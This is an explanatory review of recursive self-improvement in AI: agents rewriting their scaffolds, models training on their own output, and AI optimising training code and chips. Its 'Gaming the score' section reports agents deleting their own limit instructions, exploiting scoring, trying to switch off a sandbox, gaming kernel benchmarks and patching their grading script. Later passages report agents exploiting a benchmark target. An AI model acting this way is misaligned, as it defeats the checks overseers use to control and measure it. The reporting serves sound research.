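In one run that Ren and colleagues analysed afterwards, most of ELITE's gain came from the first accepted successor, which raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four more accepted successors added only 5.0 points in total, and the other five rounds produced no usable successor. Having less room to improve explains only part of this slowdown. The first successor cut the number of failed tasks from 24 to 11 (54%), while the next four together cut it from 11 to 8 (27%). Because each round followed the same procedure, these shrinking gains look like the opposite of recursive gain.

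A second experiment, which used Claude Opus 5.5 and an established scaffold called mini-swe-agent, levelled off less abruptly. The first accepted successor solved one more task than the original, the next two together added four, and the last three together added two. The score rose from 71.7% to 83.3%. With only 60 tasks, such small differences could easily be noise.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work closer to AI research. The paper's system, AIDE², gives each candidate agent a fixed budget in dollars to improve other programs. The tasks include training machine-learning models, solving optimisation puzzles and improving the scaffolds of other agents. The system grades the results on data the candidate never sees, and keeps a rewrite only if it beats the best grade so far.

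In an eight-day run, AIDE² accepted seven of 99 proposals, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The researchers' company, Weco AI, had developed its production agent over two years, and that agent scored 0.749. AIDE² accepted its first two rewrites within six proposals, but each of the other five took another 8 to 22 proposals. It accepted only two rewrites in one further run and four in another.

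The final agent had learned to switch between several strategies instead of always refining its best solution. It also replaced the full history in its prompts with short summaries, which made the prompts 7 to 50 times shorter on four outside benchmarks. On a fixed budget, shorter prompts leave money for more attempts. The final agent matched or beat the production agent on all four benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, a subject the selection tasks didn't cover. But the version from step 47, two accepted rewrites earlier, did better than the final agent on two of the four.

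### Gaming the score

An agent can also raise its score without getting better at the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. Zelikman and colleagues first wrote the spending limits into the improver's prompt. In later rounds, the improver deleted these instructions and tried to exploit the scoring, so the researchers moved the limits into the description of the score. Some of the code GPT-4 wrote also tried to switch off the sandbox meant to contain the program.

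AIDE² produced a more encouraging result. Srikanth and colleagues asked its agents to speed up kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips, and checked whether a speed-up measured in isolation survived when the kernel ran inside a real training program. The original agent gamed the measurement in 55% of 38 cases, the final one in 32% and the company's production agent in 39%. The loop had never selected for less gaming. The researchers couldn't tell which rewrites caused the change, though the final agent's prompts include a reminder that hidden data will decide the score.

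In one of the accepted changes, the agent patched a scoring script that had crashed whenever a single test case failed. The researchers describe the patch as a repair rather than an exploit, but it shows that the agent could alter part of the system that graded it. An agent with such access could raise its grade without doing better research.

### Whether better agents are better improvers

During AIDE²'s eight-day run, Weco's production agent wrote all 99 proposals using Claude Opus 4.7, and the agents it improved never replaced it. Srikanth and colleagues tested such a replacement separately in what they call the ignition test. They started with the agent from step 47 and ran 50 more rounds, with either that agent or the production agent writing the changes. They repeated each version three times.

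The average final grades were 0.780 with the improved agent in charge and 0.782 with the production agent. The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 proposals, and the production agent after about 40. The improved agent may therefore need only about half as many proposals for a similar gain, but the researchers call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs. Both averages are close to the 0.778 that the original run reached, so a ceiling on the grade may have hidden a difference in skill.

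The ignition test is easier to pass than Sunehag's. Both improvers start from the same agent, so neither has to make up for improvement getting harder with each round. An agent could therefore pass the test even if the loop as a whole were slowing down.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that an improver can itself improve. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a hand-written procedure turns test results into instructions for the next change, and the agents can't edit it. A hyperagent puts the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes changes in one program, and can rewrite both. Hyperagents raised their score on Polyglot from 8.4% to 26.7%, which was no clear advantage over the Darwin Gödel Machine. An advantage appeared when the researchers moved the improvers to a new subject.

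Researchers used agents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robot training to improve an agent that grades solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each improver, allowed it 50 attempts and measured how far the best result beat the starting agent. The original improver had a median gain of zero. Improvers from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had customised for the first two subjects also gained about nothing. Hyperagents made a large gain, and a further comparison showed that nearly all of it came from the transferred improver rather than the transferred task solver. The hyperagents had given themselves persistent memory and performance tracking, which are useful in any subject.

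Sunehag's test requires a single step to produce a larger gain from the same number of attempts. But the experiment compares improvers from before and after a whole run, so it doesn't show a chain in which each successor outdoes its producer. The improvers may also have spent different amounts on tokens over the same number of attempts. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so fixing that fault could account for part of the gain. The researchers say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

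### The cost of checking changes

Testing candidates usually takes more tokens than writing them. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) counted every token that six methods used on two series of tasks, one with 105 tasks in software repositories and the other with 89 at a computer terminal. They ran each series with two models and scored each task before the agent could learn from it. Their "RSI tax" is the number of tokens used for self-improvement rather than for the tasks.

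Three of the methods, Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI, repeatedly generate and test new scaffold code or skill files. In every setting, their tax exceeded the cost of doing the tasks, by 9% to 293%. Verification made up 74.8% of the tax for Meta-Harness, 78.1% for EvoSkill and 93.6% for RRSI. A much simpler method kept one short note, revised it after failures and never tested the revisions. It matched or beat the other three in accuracy and used 65.6% to 71.0% fewer tokens on average.

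In the terminal series with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the unmodified agent solved 62 of 89 tasks with 186 million tokens. Meta-Harness solved 69 with 763 million, and the agent with the note solved 70 with 215 million, though a difference of one task means little. Each additional solved task therefore took about 82 million more tokens with Meta-Harness and under 4 million more with the note.

These short series put methods with a high tax at a disadvantage, since a lasting improvement could make up for its tax over thousands of later tasks. However, 53% of Meta-Harness's tax across all settings was spent on versions that were not used for any later task in the series.

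ELITE used about 80 million tokens per run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, against 2.9 billion for the Darwin Gödel Machine. It still needs basic checks to confirm that each successor runs. When Ren and colleagues removed these checks, the average score across the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the unmodified agent's 62.7%.

Smaller gains are also harder to verify by test scores. For the gap between an agent that solves 86% of tasks and one that solves 85% to equal two standard errors, each agent must be tested on nearly 10,000 independent tasks. Halving the gap roughly quadruples that number. Giving both agents the same tasks reduces the total, but small improvements still need far more testing than large ones. Comparing two improvers is harder still because each trial requires a complete run of the loop. Srikanth and colleagues judged that the extra runs needed to settle their ignition test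 would cost too much.

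## Models that train on what they generate

A second kind of self-improvement loop changes the model's weights instead of its scaffold. The model writes answers, and often the problems too. A filter selects the better ones, and the model trains on them. The trained model then generates the data for the next round.

The filter determines whether the model learns anything. Suppose a share *p* of the answers is right, and the filter accepts a share *a* of the right answers and a share *b* of the wrong ones. After filtering, the share of right answers is

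*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If half of a model's answers are right (*p* = 0.5) and a filter accepts 90% of right answers (*a* = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (*b* = 0.1), then 90% of the accepted answers are right, so the model trains on better work than it usually produces. Filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by *a*/*b*, which is 9 here. If the filter accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the factor is 1 and the accepted answers are no better than the original output. Most current systems use reinforcement learning, which applies the same principle by making high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

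### Self-play in games

In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself and learns from the results. *LongZero* (2026) traces learning without human data back to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017. AlphaGo Zero started from the rules and random play. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations and usually found a better move than its neural network would have chosen alone. The network then trained to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game, and the improved network made the next search stronger.

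After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and after three days it beat that version by 100 games to 0. Its improvement slowed as training went on.

Go suits this method unusually well. The winner can be determined from the rules without error and with almost no computation, and the opponent always has the right strength because it is the same program. A language model has neither advantage on most tasks, so researchers have to find other ways to grade its answers and to supply problems of suitable difficulty.

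### Models that judge their own answers

The simplest substitute for the rules of a game is the model's own judgement. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had Meta's Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights write several answers to each prompt and grade them. The model then trained to prefer its highest-graded answer to its lowest-graded one. On a benchmark of everyday requests, its answers beat those of GPT-4 Turbo 9.9% of the time before the first round of self-grading, 15.4% after it and 20.4% after the second. However, the answers more than doubled in length, and the benchmark's automatic judge favoured long answers.

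A model that grades itself can also reinforce its own mistakes. *Co-rewarding* reports that self-rewarding methods for reasoning often collapse during training because of a "self-consistent illusion," in which the model earns rewards for answers that agree with one another, whether or not they are right. The paper addresses this by also checking whether the model's answers agree across similar questions that are worded differently.

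### Problems that a computer can check

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model write programming problems and solve them. As proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input. Python runs the program twice to confirm that it works and gives the same output each time. As solver, the model has to work out the output from the program and input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits example inputs and outputs. Python then checks the answer. The loop started from one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

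The proposer receives no reward for a task that the solver always or never solves. For any other task, the reward is one minus the solver's success rate, so it is highest for tasks that the solver solves only occasionally. This keeps the tasks near the limit of the model's ability as that limit moves.

A 7B coding model (one with 7 billion weights) improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of coding and mathematics benchmarks. This was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems people had selected. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although all the training tasks were about code. Larger models gained more, with average scores rising by 5.7 points for a 3B model, 10.2 for the 7B model and 13.2 for a 14B model. On tasks similar to the training tasks, the 3B model levelled off, while the two larger models were still improving after 200 training steps.

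### How much each round adds

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also removed the Python check. Two copies of one model become a Challenger, which writes mathematics questions, and a Solver, which answers each question ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct. The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the ten answers match the most common one, and the Solver trains only on questions where three to seven match. The table gives the Solver's average score on mathematics benchmarks after each round of 15 training steps.

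| Model size | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| 1.7B | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| 4B | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |
| 8B | 48.64 | 52.39 | 53.24 | 53.62 | – |

The first round brought most of the gain at every size. The 4B model gained 5.5 points in the first round, 0.4 in the second and 0.6 in the third, then lost 2.6 in the fourth. The 8B model gained 3.8, 0.9 and 0.4. Larger models kept improving for longer. Running out of room to improve can't explain the losses, since every model was still far below a perfect score.

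A control experiment separates the effect of practice from the effect of training the Challenger. The 8B model gained 3.5 points when an untrained Challenger wrote the questions, compared with 5.1 in the full system. The 4B model gained 2.4 and 7.4 points, respectively. So the larger model got about two thirds of its improvement without the Challenger getting any better at writing questions.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) kept a similar loop going for much longer. It added a third model, a Judge, which scores the Solver's answers and trains alongside the other two. The Judge learns to prefer the Solver's answers to the Challenger's, since only the Solver has practised answering. It also learns to prefer answers assembled from solved subtasks to those written in a single attempt. Neither kind of label depends on the Judge's own scores.

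A 4B model trained with J-Zero improved in each of ten rounds, rising from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. In the same experiments, R-Zero peaked after two rounds. J-Zero's gains average about one point per round, and its scores could have risen every round even if the gains were slowly shrinking. Chu and colleagues also used the benchmark scores to decide when to stop each method, which somewhat inflates all the final scores.

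### The gap between generating and verifying

A model can learn from its own output only if something recognises good answers more reliably than the model produces them. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. The gap is wide for sudoku, which is hard to solve but easy to check, and narrow for predictions about next year's politics, which are about as hard to judge as to make.

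In R-Zero, the gap between the Solver's accuracy and the majority vote's narrowed after the first round. Huang and colleagues measured both on 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, using GPT-4o's answers as the standard of correctness. The starting model was right on 48% of the first round's questions and the majority vote on 79%, which gave the Solver a gap of 31 points to learn from. In the second round, the Solver from the round before was right on 53% and the vote on 69%, a gap of 16 points. In the third, the figures were 45% and 63%, a gap of 18 points. The Solver's gains were also smaller after the first round.

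As questions become harder, the vote also reinforces more mistakes. Suppose the Solver gives the right answer four times out of ten and the same wrong answer five times. The vote labels the wrong answer as correct, and training makes the mistake more common. This happens often in R-Zero because it selects questions to which the Solver gives inconsistent answers.

Chu and colleagues tested the limit more directly by freezing the Judge. The system kept pace with the full version for about three rounds, then levelled off. They conclude that by then the fixed Judge could no longer distinguish the Solver's good answers from its bad ones. Even so, the system with the frozen Judge achieved 7.8 of the full version's 9.5 points of improvement on checkable tasks. Freezing the Judge made more difference on open-ended tasks, where nothing else could check the answers, and the system achieved 6.8 of the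 full version's 11.2 points.

Training the Judge on the loop's own output is also risky. The labels mark the answer assembled from subtasks as the better of each pair, but when Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the first round's pairs, it chose that answer only 21% of the time. Most of those labels were therefore probably wrong. The labels became reliable after the third round, once the Solver could solve the subtasks. Until then, most of the useful information came from the comparisons between Solver and Challenger.

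Checking the problems may matter more than checking the answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) varied two parts of a self-play loop, the gate that decides which generated tasks enter the training set and the reward for solving them. With a strict gate, training stayed stable under every reward tested, including one based only on the model's agreement with itself, but none of the rewards prevented collapse without the gate. When the solver's reward came from self-agreement, giving the task proposer access to correct answers made collapse faster, because clean tasks led the solver more quickly to answers that were consistent but wrong.

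### Where new information comes from

Systems with "zero" in their names use no human problems for self-training, but they start from models already trained on vast amounts of human writing. Part of their gain comes from using knowledge from that writing more consistently. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that interprets self-improvement as "sharpening", in which training makes a model's already likely answers even more likely. This helps a model answer more reliably when it already often finds the right answer, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

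Other loops bring in information from outside. Absolute Zero runs programs in Python to find out what they do, and in formal mathematics a proof checker such as Lean checks every step of a proof. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains its proposer and solver with a search engine, so they can learn from documents that neither has memorised. J-Zero's Judge starts as an existing reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, so its grades reflect human preferences.

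Human examples also remain useful. R-Zero's 4B model scored 48.99 after training on human-labelled mathematics problems, almost the same as its best score from self-play, 49.07. It scored 51.34 after self-play followed by training on the human labels, so the two sources partly complemented each other. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds human input to the loop by showing the Challenger a few human problems and mixing others into the Solver's training.

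Relying on human examples can also limit how much a model can improve. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes SPIN, a method that trains a model to prefer human-written answers to those of its own previous version. In theory, the model's answers converge on the distribution of the human answers, at which point the model can learn nothing more from them.

Self-play can also run out of useful problems. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied self-play on coding tasks in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. They argue that it stalls when it produces more data but no more information that the model can learn. They propose bringing in outside material and giving the model more capacity as the tasks grow richer.

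*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that a proposer's problems stopped varying in meaningful ways early in training, although common measures of word variety didn't show this. According to the paper, this happens because in language, unlike in games, a proposer can earn its reward without learning what makes a question hard. Blocking part of the proposer's vocabulary made its problems more varied and improved an 8B solver by 4.4 points on average.

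### Model collapse

Without a filter or fresh data, repeated training on generated text makes a model worse. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Each generation lost some of the rarer content and added errors. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was much smaller when each training set kept a random tenth of the original data.

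Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the experiment replaced old data at every step, while in practice generated text accumulates alongside human text. They compared the two cases for several kinds of model and found that keeping the old data prevented the collapse.

They also derived the difference mathematically for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If each generation replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the *k*-th batch is 1/*k* of the total and adds an error proportional to 1/*k*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the total error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first generation. After ten generations, the error is 10 times the first generation's if the data are replaced and about 1.55 times if they accumulate.

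Accumulating data limits the damage, but even in this model the error never falls below its starting level. To improve, the loop needs a filter that separates better output from worse. Even then, a higher score can hide a loss of variety. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* cites a "self-improvement reversal", in which models became more accurate on their first attempt but gave less diverse answers and did worse on unfamiliar tasks.

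### Direct editing of weights

In November 2026 the Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *递归自我改进* that a 27B model had edited its own weights, improving over eight consecutive rounds and gaining 6.6 percentage points on unseen mathematics problems. The result comes from *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026). In each session the model received its graded answers to practice problems, inspected its weights and internal activity, and wrote code to change the weights. It could run itself up to 20 times to test its changes but could not use ordinary training. After a final check on reserved problems, it decided whether to submit the edit.

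Each of the eight rounds started from the original weights, so none built on an earlier one. The model submitted nothing in five of them. The edits it submitted in the other three scored 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8% on 490 unseen problems, compared with 57.2% for the original model. The first gain was within the margin of error. The rounds differed only in their random seed, so the rising order was luck, which has a one in six chance of happening with three independent results.

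The best edit raised one setting by the same amount in all 48 layers of one type. The original model sometimes repeated a sentence until it reached the length limit, and after the edit fewer answers reached that limit. At least part of the gain therefore came from finishing more answers rather than from better mathematics.

Smaller models from the same family fared worse. A 2B model made no edit, a 4B model withdrew its changes after they broke it in tests, and a 9B model submitted an edit that cut its score from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. But the 27B model also withdrew its edit under the length limit used for all the models. Its gains came in sessions with a shorter limit, which reduced the compute needed for tests. The smaller models had no such sessions. Fan and colleagues suggest letting an edited model run the next session, which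 would test whether the improvements can build on one another.

### Data, graders and environments at AI companies

Companies train new models on the output of current ones, usually with an outside check. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that training its largest model on that model's own programming answers did not help and could make it worse. The answers became useful once Meta ran the generated programs and had the model correct its errors. Earlier versions of the model also graded code samples for correctness and style, and Meta kept only those with the highest scores.

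The Chinese company DeepSeek selected about 600,000 reasoning examples from the output of an intermediate model to train the final version of R1, its 2025 reasoning model. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released later that year, an AI agent built more than 1,800 training environments. In each one, the agent set up a database and tools, wrote tasks that were hard to solve but easy to verify, and supplied a program to check the solutions. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model could solve at least once in 100 attempts.

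## AI that optimises training code, kernels and chips

AI can also make its successors cheaper to train. If a faster program shortens a training run by 10%, the developer can do 11% more training on the same chips in the same time. Such improvements are easier to check than generated data, because the developer only has to confirm that the new program produces the same result in less time.

### Searching for faster programs

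AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses the company's Gemini models to search for better programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, a working program and an evaluator that scores new versions. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from a database and prompts a language model to modify them. It compiles the new code, runs the evaluator and adds only correct, high-ranking programs to the database. It also selects for variety, for instance in program length, to keep the search from narrowing to one idea.

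AlphaEvolve's loop resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's, except that it improves other programs instead of its own scaffold. This approach works well for kernels because a computer can measure their correctness and speed. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) describes a similar system that gives the model feedback after each attempt on whether the kernel compiled, whether its output was right, how fast it ran and what errors occurred.

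### How a 23% speed-up became a 1% saving

Training a language model involves multiplying very large tables of numbers. A kernel splits each multiplication into smaller blocks, and the best block size depends on the chip and on the shape of the tables. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the block size. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule made an important kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

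The saving was so much smaller than the speed-up because the kernel accounts for only a small part of training. If it takes up a share *f* of the training time and becomes *s* times as fast, the new training time, as a fraction of the old, is

(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*.

With *s* = 1.23, a 1% saving implies that *f* was about 5.3%. Speeding up the same kernel further would have saved little more:

| Speed of kernel relative to original | Training time saved |
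|---|---|
| 1.23 times | 1.0% |
| 2 times | 2.7% |
| 10 times | 4.8% |
| 52 times | 5.2% |
| Instant | 5.3% |

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it improves by 1% about every three days. Google would need to find about 110 kernel improvements of this size a year to match that pace through kernels alone.

Since Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, this is a feedback loop, but a 1% saving does very little to make the next Gemini a better programmer. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres. Google Cloud says this continuously recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources. That has about the same effect as owning 0.7% more machines.

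A year later, DeepMind's progress report *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of Google's infrastructure. In two days it had found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. Google Cloud still cites the 1% figure as the system's effect on Gemini's training time. Outside companies have had larger gains in training speed. According to daily.dev, the payments company Klarna doubled its training speed for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and the chemistry software company Schrödinger trained one kind of model four times as fast. Their original code may have left more room for improvement than Google's.

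### The 52-fold speed-up on Anthropic's test

AI has achieved far larger speed-ups on test tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company runs on every new model, in which the model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, measures the time and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

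This is strong evidence that models have become better at the task, since the code and the checks stayed the same. But Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, and that it doesn't represent a real-world training speed-up. If a person can make a program four times as fast in a day, it wasn't thoroughly optimised to begin with. The human estimate also covers only up to eight hours of work, so it doesn't show how much faster a person could make the code in a month.

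Gains shrink when the starting code is better. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy set an agent to work on his own training code for a small model. In about two days, the agent tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, cutting the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements when he tuned the code by hand, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking research.

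A test task also leaves out much of what a laboratory does. Someone has already chosen the task's goal and built a reliable way to measure success, and each attempt costs little. In a laboratory, developers may have to spend millions of dollars on training before they know whether a new training method works on a large model. Even a perfect solution to a test task speeds up only one part of the laboratory's work.

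### NanoGPT and the expenditure horizon

The NanoGPT speedrun, a harder test, is a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed standard of text prediction as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. Some of their ideas also work on much larger models. One contributor invented Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training, which cut the NanoGPT time by 21%. The developers of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, later adopted it.

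In July 2026, METR (2026) used the speedrun to compare spending on agents with spending on people. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more below that budget, and the person achieves more above it. The measure works only as long as the agent's returns fall faster than the person's, so an agent that did better at every budget would have no horizon.

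To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. By their estimates, the six records took about 140 hours and improved training time by 9.8% in total, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, then corrected its estimates because they were lower than the contributors'. This gave about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The cost per 1% stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, which would put β, the rate at which ideas become harder to find, near zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

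METR then gave agents based on six different models up to $10,000 each and access to 32 H100 chips. The agents started from a record set in March 2026, a training time of 85.56 seconds. In most runs, experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost. Because training times vary by chance, METR reran every claimed improvement more than 40 times. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in these reruns. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300.

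The two newest models did best. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a genuine speed-up of about 1.5% and a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and $2,300. At METR's estimate of human costs, spending the full $10,000 on people would have bought an improvement of about 4%. The horizons, unlike the speed-ups, depend heavily on that estimate. If a person could produce a 1% improvement for $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 would fall to $120, and if the same improvement cost $10,000, it would rise to $14,400.

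The maintainer of the speedrun judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adopting. He liked GPT-5.5's faster method of loading data, which the agent had found by studying how long each part of a training step took. He rejected changes that exploited the exact target, such as no longer updating part of the network once the model was very close to it. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and as less useful for other models than people's contributions.

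The experiment may understate what the agents could do elsewhere. The starting code already included improvements by AI, and METR thinks its set-up led the agents to run too many experiments. The study also tested only agents working alone, so it doesn't measure how much they could help a human contributor. An earlier version made the agents look better than they were, because METR started them from a 2024 record and Claude Opus 4.7 applied improvements it remembered from later records. METR discarded those runs, and found no sign that any model knew the records that followed the March 2026 starting point.

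The speed-ups of 52-fold, 11% and 1.5% came from code with progressively less room for improvement. The three tests used different models, but the starting code probably explains most of the difference. A laboratory's main training code is probably closer to NanoGPT than to the code in Anthropic's test, because the laboratory's engineers have strong reasons to optimise it.

### The apple-picking model

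Cunningham and Shetty compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. The robot may find apples that people have overlooked, but it soon runs out of those it can reach. People work more slowly but can pick from the whole tree.

In their model, the share of possible improvements that nobody has found yet is

*h* · e^(−*px* − *qy*) + (1 − *h*) · e^(−*px*).

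Here *h* is the share of improvements that agents can find, and e is about 2.718. Spending on people is *x* and spending on agents is *y*, while *p* and *q* are the rates at which people and agents find improvements per unit of spending. Spending on agents shrinks only the first term, so without spending on people, the unfound share cannot fall below 1 − *h*.

As an illustration, suppose agents can reach 30% of the improvements and find them ten times as fast as people do, with *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 1 per $1,000. These values are not estimates.

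| Budget | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| $2,000 | 25.9% | 18.1% |
| $4,000 | 29.5% | 33.0% |
| $10,000 | 30.0% | 63.2% |

Agents find 19% of the improvements with the first $1,000 and only another 7% with the second. This explains how an agent can beat a person on a small budget even though running it twice doesn't double the gain. The expenditure horizon in this example is about $3,400. It makes sense to switch to people much earlier, at about $1,350, because each additional dollar then buys more improvement from people than from agents. By that point the agents have done work that would have cost about $2,500 with people alone, so the saving is a little under $1,200.

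After the switch, people find the same percentage of the remaining improvements per dollar as before, so the agents have brought progress forward once without raising its long-run pace. This differs from models in which AI permanently multiplies researchers' productivity or fully replaces them. A stronger AI model can find harder improvements, which causes another jump. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smoother than a series of jumps, because companies release new models often and people's discoveries create new openings for agents.

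One loose estimate from evidence up to March 2026 puts an agent's contribution to a well-optimised problem at between a week and a month of professional work. METR's later result for Opus 4.8, $3,300, is smaller. At $150 an hour, that pays for 22 hours of work, or about three working days.

The jumps can still add up to self-sustaining acceleration if each doubling of the agents' time horizon leads to more than one further doubling. That depends on how many undiscovered improvements slightly more capable agents could find. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that agents can find relatively few in pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from text, because testing a change at full scale is slow and expensive. Better prompts and scaffolds are easier to search for. Their model leaves out AI's other contribution, making human researchers faster.

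### Why gains can come in spurts

Even an agent that could find every improvement in one part of the training process might speed up overall progress only temporarily. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and give two reasons why it may end.

One limit on kernel optimisation is the chip's maximum speed. A kernel that runs at 50% of that speed can become only twice as fast, however capable the AI, and a kernel at 90% can become only 11% faster. Other parts of training have much more room for improvement. For example, the compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold.

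The other reason, as noted earlier, is that unimproved parts come to dominate the cost. For two parts with efficiencies *A*₁ and *A*₂ whose compute costs add up, overall efficiency *A* follows from

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

If *A*₁ and *A*₂ both start at 2, *A* is 1. Doubling *A*₂ to 4 raises *A* by 33%, to 1.33. The next three doublings of *A*₂ raise *A* by only 20%, 11% and 6%.

This can also turn a supercritical loop subcritical. Suppose AI improves only a part that accounts for 90% of the training cost, and the loop gain would be 1.5 if that part were the whole process. With β = 0.5, Cunningham and colleagues' condition implies that overall progress speeds up at first, but stops speeding up once the part is 1.5 times as efficient as it was and overall efficiency has risen by 43%. After that, efficiency keeps improving at a falling rate.

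Spurts of acceleration seem likely because AI doesn't help equally with every part of training. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where checking a result takes few resources, such as making finished models run more efficiently, and smaller gains in designing new network architectures. For acceleration to last, AI would have to become useful in areas where checking takes more resources before the easier gains run out.

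### Designing chips and making them

AI systems also help design the chips that later AI systems will run on. Engineers describe a chip's circuits in code, then revise the code to save power and space. Automatic checks can confirm that a revised circuit still does the same calculation, so AI can search for better circuits in the same way it searches for better kernels. AlphaEvolve's first contribution to Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, was to remove unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. The contribution was modest because other design software independently found the same saving at a later stage.

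According to DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* report, Google was regularly using the system by May 2026 to design the next generation of TPUs. Huxiu reports that OpenAI claims improvements of up to about 14% in the power use, performance and area of its chip designs. Even if all of that became extra speed, it would equal less than six weeks of growth in the supply of chips, based on an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues that the supply grows about 3.3-fold a year.

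A better design also has no effect on training until a factory has made the chips and a data centre has installed them. If the new chips were 14% faster but supplied only 30% of a company's computing power, its total would rise by about 4%. Smaller circuits let a factory fit more chips on each silicon wafer, but they don't increase the number of factories. Anthropic thinks the pace of chip production, rather than intelligence, may limit AI progress.

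Using AI to design chips faster does not shorten the time needed to manufacture and install them. If a new chip took 18 months to design and another 12 to manufacture and install, halving the design time would shorten the whole cycle from 30 months to 21. Even if AI could design the chip instantly, the cycle would still take 12 months.

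## How much AI speeds up research inside the laboratories

Nobody can time a research staff's work the way a computer times a kernel, and estimates of how much AI speeds up that work differ widely. According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its employees reported a twelvefold productivity gain, while the pace of improvement in its models doubled.

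These figures describe different stages of one process. Engineers write code to finish tasks, finished tasks add to a researcher's output, and research leads to more capable models. A gain at one stage produces a smaller gain at the next, because each stage also depends on work or resources that AI has improved less.

### From code to finished tasks

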